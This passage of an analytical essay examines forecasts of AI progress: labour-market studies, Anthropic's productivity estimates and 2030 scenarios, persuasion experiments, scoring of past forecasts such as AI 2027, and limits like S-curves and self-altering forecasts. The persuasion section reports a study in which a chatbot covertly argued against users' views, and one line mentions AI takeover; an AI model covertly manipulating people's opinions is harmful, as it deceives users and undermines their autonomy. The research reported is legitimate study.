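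Eurofound found that hiring had slowed for everyone. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% for young people and from 10.2% to 8.9% for people aged 30 to 49. The proportional drop was slightly smaller for young people, at 11% against 13%. But the 15-to-29 age group includes many people with years of experience, so its average could hide a problem that affects only those in their first office job. Eurofound also classified occupations by how much their workers actually use AI, while ifo classified them by AI's potential to do the work. Both studies may therefore be right about the groups they measured.

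None of these results is close to a loss of half. If employment of young Americans in exposed occupations kept falling at its average rate since November 2022, by May 2030 it would be about 22% below its November 2022 level. Employment would have to fall much faster for Amodei's forecast to come true. That could happen if AI improves as fast as he expects, but the data so far don't show it.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sounds more cautious than Amodei. He wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market, as reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The next month, in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026), he pointed out that only one in five US companies used AI in any part of their business, and that AI did not systematically handle all the tasks of any job.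 These observations describe the present, so they don't contradict a forecast for 2030. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company, where adoption is no obstacle, has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Other employers may follow, though few have work that suits AI as well as software does.

### Forecasts for the whole economy

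Anthropic's January index also estimates how much AI could add to US productivity over a decade. The method multiplies the natural logarithm of each task's speed-up by the task's share of all wages, then adds up the results. A task that accounts for 1% of wages and goes nine times as fast adds 0.01 × ln 9, or 2.2%, in total, which is about 0.2 percentage points a year over ten years. The speed-ups come from Claude's own estimates of how long people would take with and without its help.

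| Assumption | Extra productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Speed-ups taken at face value | 1.8 |
| Speed-ups reduced to allow for failures | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest of a job | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Failures and slow tasks together | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Speed-ups at face value, with very rare tasks included | About 5 |

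The data are similar in every row, so the eightfold spread comes almost entirely from assumptions. The last row is the most worrying for anyone using the headline figure. Anthropic left out tasks that appeared fewer than 200 times in a million conversations, and chose this cutoff because it reproduced an earlier estimate of 1.8. Counting a rare task assumes that everyone who does it will eventually get the same speed-up as the few who already use Claude for it. That may be too generous, but leaving out all rare tasks assumes that none of them will ever get faster.

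The estimate of 0.6 to 0.8 allows for failures and slow tasks, which is more realistic for the models of 2025, so it is the best of these figures if AI stops improving. Few people expect AI to stop improving, and the method cannot account for better models.

In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models each job as a bundle of tasks that AI may automate, assist with or leave unchanged, and allows for new tasks that AI creates. Users enter their own expectations for AI's abilities and adoption, and the model calculates the US economy of 2030. Rzeczpospolita's *Wiadomo kto zapłaci za rewolucję AI* and The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) give the results for three scenarios. The last row of the table combines their figures for output and labour's share, assuming that share would be 60% without AI.

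| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI does | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| US output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| White-collar unemployment | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of output | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total pay compared with no AI | 0.6% higher | 1.3% higher | About the same |

In the extreme scenario, which assumes that AI improves itself, the economy is a third larger but workers as a group earn no more than they would have without AI. White-collar workers' real wages are 11.5% lower. Almost all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

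The National's report opens with the claim that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed within four years. The model's figure is 17.9%, which is less than one in five, and it applies only under the extreme assumptions. The scenarios have no probabilities attached.

The model also shows that Amodei's forecast doesn't require mass unemployment. In the substantial scenario, white-collar employment falls by almost 4%. If entry-level jobs made up a tenth of white-collar employment and accounted for the whole loss, nearly 40% of them would disappear, while white-collar unemployment stayed at 4.5%. National statistics could therefore look normal while new graduates had great trouble finding work.

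### Persuasion inside and outside experiments

AI's effects on politics depend just as much on the setting. There is now little doubt that AI can persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, and almost three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

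*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether this supports a forecast that chatbots will shift public opinion on a large scale. The study randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

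Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On the researchers' finer attitude scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect (0.36 standard deviations versus 0.034).

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy. An experimenter can assign someone to discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but outside an experiment the user normally has to raise the subject. How much the experiments overstate the danger depends on how many people would choose such a conversation. If one voter in 20 had one, and each moved by 21 points, average opinion would shift by about 1 point, roughly as much as if every voter had used the covert chatbot for eight weeks. Opposing campaigns could also use the same technology and cancel out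 some of each other's gains.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuasion has succeeded in studies but has not shown up in the real world. He regards this as a warning for other forecasts, because persuasion is one of the few abilities without a clear right answer whose test results can be compared with real effects. The lack of visible cases is weaker evidence than the experiment, since successful covert campaigns are hard to detect. The experiment, however, covered only one policy and eight weeks. A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election, and people who come to rely on a personal agent for news or advice may give it many more chances to persuade them than these participants did.

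## Scoring past forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo has said he got AI persuasion wrong in a scenario he wrote in 2021. The blog Second Thoughts quotes him as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". This admission doesn't show whether his forecasts are better or worse than other people's. Comparing them requires scoring everyone's forecasts in the same way, on questions chosen before anyone knows the answers.

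### The Brier score and calibration

On the Brier score, the squared error that ForecastBench uses, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says q. Over many such events, the forecaster's average score will be:

average score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster receives because the event is uncertain, and it is largest when the true chance is 50%. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the score, and forecasters do best by giving their honest probability.

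This makes scores on different sets of questions hard to compare. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI, while superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would average 0.21 on events with a 70% chance and about 0.08 on events with a 91% chance, so the whole gap could come from differences between the questions. Metaculus was responding to critics who had called its performance "near chance", and argued that they could conclude this only by picking a small subset of its questions or by treating 0.207 as no better than a coin flip.

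Calibration is a separate test of whether the events forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Forecasters can pass it without knowing much. If two-thirds of a set of questions resolve "no", someone who gives each one a 33% chance of "yes" is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.22, where 0 is the best possible score.

### The 2022 tournament

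In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises those answers.

One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to what happened, which was that AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%. The scores are:

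- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84
- A coin flip: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

Both groups scored far worse than a coin flip here, but if no system had reached gold, they would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007, far better than a coin flip. On average, the forecast closer to the true chance gets the better score. The experts' forecast was therefore better if the true chance in 2022 was above about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts, but we can't determine the true chance from a single gold medal.

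The experts also gave more probability to the actual outcome on the tournament's three AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

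If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how quickly language models improved. If we count them as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts also expected faster progress on AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

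Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

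### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created the MATH benchmark, started a forecasting contest in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes by predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the first results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
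|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt thought even that was too optimistic.

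The size of the MATH error depended on when one result was released. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on June 30, the day the question resolved. If the result had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low, even though the forecasters' understanding of AI would have been the same.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which made some forecasts look more confident than they were. This doesn't fully excuse the forecasters, because Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, used different software and still gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for that forecast.

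Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score had risen to 69.6%. Steinhardt had registered his predictions in advance, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt provisionally ranked the 2022 tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus. He warned that his good result rested on only two questions.

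A participant in both contests said they skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result months before it was public. Other insiders might answer such questions anyway, so a high score in a contest like this can reflect access to a lab rather than skill.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the typical forecast of benchmark scores was much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, many of them early in AI careers. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

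| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
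| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

An outdated starting figure in the survey explains roughly 40% of the revenue error. Respondents were given $4.7 billion as the companies' revenue, but the OpenAI part of that was months old, and the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure.

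Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. But if all three probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of bad calibration. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so a fourth question on that category can't be scored.

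The survey's 2026 edition covers a year that hasn't ended, but Ajeya Cotra has already reviewed her own forecasts for it. In January she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports progress as of mid-August. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. A coherent four-minute film seemed close, and it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, Cotra thought AI had managed to write a publishable mathematics paper "in spirit", but organising a wedding was still far off.

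Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and the August results were roughly on track for that. She could therefore finish the year well calibrated about which tasks AI can do, even though she expected some of them to take longer.

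Lab leaders have been too early at least once. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code came true for Anthropic as a whole about a year later than he forecast. Most of the lab leaders' larger predictions aren't due yet. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Those predictions come due around 2030, but without an agreed definition of AGI, the lab heads could still dispute whether it had arrived.

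### How the authors grade AI 2027

The "AI 2027" scenario is easier to score than a chief executive's remark because it makes many numerical predictions for specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculate a "pace of progress" multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall multiplier at about 0.65, which means the world needs about ten months to get as far as the scenario got in six and a half.

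They also used the multiplier to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

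The 65% is an average of very different results:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, but in the scenario the leading company got there in June.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.
- AI agents sold as personal assistants appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to attract many users, as predicted.
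- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

The lower time-horizon figure is fairer for grading what readers saw in 2025, while the higher one is more useful for judging the model's assumptions.

Uplift had by far the lowest multiplier, 17%. Second Thoughts argued that the overall grade was too generous because uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had been rising about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point than the group had assumed. For example, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5, while in reality it rose from 1.0 to 1.25. Uplift has then made 0.05 of the expected 0.3 gain (17%) if measured from the scenario's starting point, but 0.25 of 0.3 (83%) if measured from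 the real one.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58–66% depending on the details. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They consider this a worse indicator, but someone who wanted to make the scenario look good could easily defend using it.

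In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90% after adding new data and dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping the benchmark predictions removed the SWE-bench miss, which would raise the average, but the computing predictions had mostly been on pace, so removing them could lower it. They did not also recalculate the figure with the original items, which makes it harder to interpret. They did report new misses. China had not merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario, and the survey measure of public concern about AI had barely moved.

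*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favorable than the February grade. It found that reality was about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. A one-month lag over six months means progress ran at about 83% of the scenario's pace. The review checked whether predicted events had happened, which is a more lenient test than measuring how far each number had moved.

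Uplift then went from the scenario's worst result to one of its best. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was accelerating progress by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. Some of this change is real, but both grades rely on estimates because nobody can measure uplift directly, so a better estimate could reverse the result again.

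### Dates that moved later, then earlier

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed its forecast. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* said the predicted date for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the 2030s. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that such reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's result at median settings, which is a different statistic.

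The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is late 2029. A reporter who compared the two could report a delay of more than two years even though the forecaster had not changed their mind.

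Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, and *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast". If we take the middle of each year, he expected events to take 39 months instead of 27, or about 70% of the scenario's pace. Real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace is therefore about as fast as he expected, or faster.

The group postponed its dates in 2025, but by less than headlines implied. The table gives the two forecasters' median dates for AI that matches or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. The group reconstructed some early figures from old statements. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026.

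| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after the surprises in Steinhardt's contest, writing that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress. In 2025 he moved it later because of corrections to the group's model and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. In 2026 both men moved their forecasts to earlier dates, and to much earlier ones after METR's November assessment.

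Nobody can say yet whether Kokotajlo's or Lifland's forecasts were closer to the truth, because the event hasn't happened. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and still five years away in January 2026, which makes his record look poor. But Lifland, who started with a much later date, moved most of the way towards Kokotajlo's.

The direction of a forecaster's revisions should also be hard to predict, because forecasters who can tell which way they will revise next should make the change now. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen about one time in 16. That is only weak evidence that he was adjusting too slowly, but others had similar experiences. A forecaster at Redwood Research found the best models of late 2025 well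 above expectations, and the early 2026 models above expectations again. This fits Mowshowitz's complaint that people waited too long to revise their forecasts.

### What a track record can prove

Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose every event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's expected lead is only 0.01 points per question. After 38 independent questions, the number resolved so far in the 2022 tournament, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about one time in four. The expected lead would reach twice its typical random error after about 340 questions. Questions about AI progress tend to be correlated, so it would take more of them.

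Forecasting records are harder to interpret because forecasters need to choose questions with clear answers. Cotra points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so her list may exaggerate overall progress. Forecasters who do well one year also may not do well the next. Cotra came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, which is unlikely to be pure luck, but by March 2026 her forecast of METR's time horizons for December 2026 already looked much too low.

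A good forecasting record over one year is even weaker evidence of accuracy over the next ten. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently hold any particular view. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to match humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

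These results make sense if the two camps disagree mainly about something that hasn't happened yet. Extending the current trend was hard to beat in the tournament, so a forecaster could score well on short-term questions by never expecting a trend to break. Over ten years, the main question is whether AI will break the trend by automating its own development. A reader of Second Thoughts observed that "AI 2027" is two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of an enormous jump afterwards, and that being right about the first doesn't imply being right about the second. Lifland expects evidence that distinguishes the two views to appear before the jump, but thinks people will need to look for it carefully.

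Long-range forecasts can also go years without a useful test. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra gives a 10% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, she will score 0.01, and someone who said 1% will score 0.0001. Both are excellent scores, and the difference between them is very weak evidence of which forecaster is right about 2030.

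The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, superforecasters will score 0.98 and experts 0.83, and the experts will again have been less wrong about a large surprise. If he hasn't, both groups will score below 0.01.

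## Limits that more data would not remove

More scored questions would show who forecasts well, and fuller lab records would show how fast AI is improving now. Other problems would remain even if every lab published everything. Most of them barely affect a forecast for next year but make one for 2036 much less reliable. The exception is that people may act on a forecast, which could make it wrong over either period.

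### Early growth and its ceiling

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so a common reply to any AI trend line is that it will turn out to be S-shaped. The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

- K is the ceiling.
- r is the growth rate at the start.
- m is the inflection point, the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling and starts to flatten.

Far below its ceiling K, this logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)). Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives 1 − y/K, so the logistic is lower than the exponential by a fraction y/K, which is the share of the ceiling it has reached.

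Suppose AI's time horizon can never exceed 120 hours. When it reaches 12 hours, unlimited exponential growth would have produced 13.3 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to reveal a difference of 1.3 hours. The growth rate would also be a tenth lower, which would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about 4.4 months. Yet the horizon would reach half its ceiling, 60 hours, only 13 months later.

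Collecting more points from the early part of a logistic curve hardly helps to estimate its ceiling. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) used a program to fit 16 slightly noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The program failed to find a fit when all the points came from before the inflection point. When the points extended to 88% of the ceiling, its estimates of the ceiling still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. A reader who tried another method reported that even 10,000 points from the lower tail determined the growth rate but not the ceiling.

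Real S-curves cause the same problem. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika virus in Brazil, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives a rule of thumb that if the data cover half the curve and are accurate to within 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by 20% in either direction, with 95% confidence. (The original study, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, gives the confidence level as 90%.) Forecasters of AI have much less accurate data and don't know whether they have seen half the curve.

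METR does not fit a logistic to its time horizons, partly because small changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted one and put the inflection point in June 2025. The best models of that summer had horizons of about two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR had already measured nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was missing from the paper's data. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which it later corrected to 12.

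Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks this first among slowdowns that forecasters announced too early. Next are the repeated official forecasts that solar power installations would level off, and United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates were about to stabilise.

Ge and colleagues wanted only to show that the data were compatible with a plateau, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. Their more complex model multiplies an S-curve for an AI model's basic abilities by another for its reasoning. Its forecasts are much the same as those from METR's trend until about July 2026. METR's November tests found some abilities still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau this year.

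But their general point still holds. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to METR's data and found that they fit the past data about equally well. Three of them reached month-long tasks, on average, between November 2027 and September 2028. The fourth had a ceiling and almost never reached them.

Anthropic's statement in June that "we have not yet seen that curve bend" is useful evidence about the coming year but very weak evidence about the coming decade. Suppose the company's measurements would reveal a 20% shortfall from exponential growth. If they show no bend, the ceiling is at least five times the current level. With an initial doubling time of four months, AI could still go from a fifth of its ceiling to half in eight months. If the measurements could reveal a 1% shortfall, the same reasoning would give about 26 months, so twenty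 times the precision adds only a year and a half of warning.

Forecasters can learn about a ceiling from evidence other than the curve. Epidemiologists know how many people a disease could infect, and engineers can calculate roughly how fast a type of jet engine could go. AI forecasters can estimate how many chips and how much electricity will be available, but they have no comparable theory of why scaling laws work or when they might fail.

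Inventions can also raise a limit. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engine, each with its own limit, before they stopped at about 3,500 km/h. In the model of Ge and colleagues, growth stays close to exponential as long as new techniques arrive to replace those that are levelling off. A ten-year forecast of AI progress therefore requires forecasting inventions.

### Predicting a discovery

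The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this is impossible. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument, which comes down to three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. We can't predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we can't predict the course of history.

Predicting exactly what a discovery will be requires already having made it. University of Turku's *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* gives the example of someone in 1901 who predicts the general theory of relativity. To say exactly what physicists would discover, that person would have needed Einstein's equations, and so would already have made the discovery. Likewise, a lab that could fully describe the training method it will use in 2030 would start using it now.

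Popper accepted some social prediction. He thought an economist might, for example, predict the effect of a tax cut under specified conditions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which may change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. By that standard, the doubling of time horizons is a trend, and we would need to know why it has held before relying on it for a decade.

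We can forecast how often discoveries happen without knowing what they will be. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that the share of well-remembered conjectures still unsolved fell exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years, so mathematicians settled about 0.6% of the open ones each year. These conjectures may not be typical, but someone who couldn't prove any of them could have used this rate to forecast how many would be settled in the next decade.

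AI research gives some support to this reply. Time horizons kept doubling every seven months until early 2025, although nobody in 2019 could have described the reasoning models that later helped sustain the trend. A forecaster who extended that rate would have done well. Progress then sped up, both in time horizons and in OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text.

The rate of discovery in mathematics has changed even more. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved over half the problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. Models have since solved a Millennium Prize problem. A half-life estimated from centuries of human work is a poor guide to the rate once AI contributes. Rates of discovery can therefore be forecast only while the methods of discovery stay roughly the same, and the main question about AI research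 is whether AI will change them.

Anthropic argues that "eureka" moments, such as the invention of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. If so, Popper's argument about unpredictable ideas matters little for forecasts one year ahead. Suppose major ideas arrive at random, once every five years on average. The chance of at least one is then 18% over the next year and 86% over ten years. Even a forecaster who knew this rate exactly would be unsure how many to expect in the decade. There is a 41% chance of at most one and a 32% chance of three or more, and these outcomes could lead to very different kinds of AI.

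### Forecasts that change the outcome

Karl Marx predicted that workers would overthrow capitalism. McDonough adds to Popper's case against him by arguing that Marx's published account of capitalism's weaknesses ironically helped capitalists correct them and so avoid the revolution.

Some of the people now forecasting very rapid AI progress hope to have the same effect. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause before their forecast for 2027 can come true. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If such warnings bring about a pause, the predicted events won't happen on time. Forecasts conditional on no pause would avoid this problem, but nobody could score them if a pause happened.

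It can be hard to tell afterwards whether people's reactions changed the outcome. *Predictability* (2020), a study of COVID-19 in Spain, calculated from early data that the epidemic had only a 26% chance of reaching a peak. Spain tightened its restrictions on March 30, and cases peaked around April 18. The study suggests that the restrictions may have played an important role, but given that 26% chance, cases might have peaked without them.

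Expectations about AI progress can also be self-fulfilling. A lab must pay for chips and data centres before it knows what the resulting models can do, so its investors are partly betting on a forecast. If optimistic investors funded a doubling of a lab's computing power, Greenblatt's formula implies that its research would go about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.45). If investors were convinced that progress was about to stall, the lab would get less money and progress would slow. It is unclear how large this effect has been, because investors also respond to revenue.

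A forecaster can try to allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose an event would have an 80% chance if nobody forecast it, and every 10 points of published probability make people cautious enough to reduce that chance by 6 points. Publishing 80% would lower the chance to 32%, but publishing 50% would lower it to 50%, so that forecast would be accurate even though people reacted to it.

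This doesn't work if the reaction is sudden. Suppose governments impose a pause as soon as the published probability reaches 50%, and the event has a 10% chance with a pause and 70% without one. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. Investment can create the opposite problem. If funding arrives only when the published probability is at least 50%, and the event has an 80% chance with funding and 20% without it, then 20% and 80% are both accurate forecasts, and which one the forecaster publishes affects whether the event happens.

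All of these calculations require knowing how people will react, which data on AI systems can't show. People could react within a year, since a lab can stop training at any time. But Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab is ahead, and that a meaningful pause would need several labs in different countries to stop, with a way to check that each had done so. The verification systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and new data centres also take time. So over one year, reactions probably won't change the outcome much unless the leading labs slow down together. Over ten years, a forecast that ignores reactions leaves out one of the main influences on the result.

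### One history and many comparisons

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Popper thought long-term prophecy was possible only for systems like that, and human society is not such a system. The arrival of AI that can do most human work would be a single event, so forecasters can't count how often similar events happened when predicted and have to choose something else to compare it with.

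AI can be compared with general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which affected almost every industry but spread slowly. The first US power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories did not see most of the productivity gains until the 1920s, after they had reorganised around electric motors. AI forecasts can also be compared with earlier ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, and the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed.

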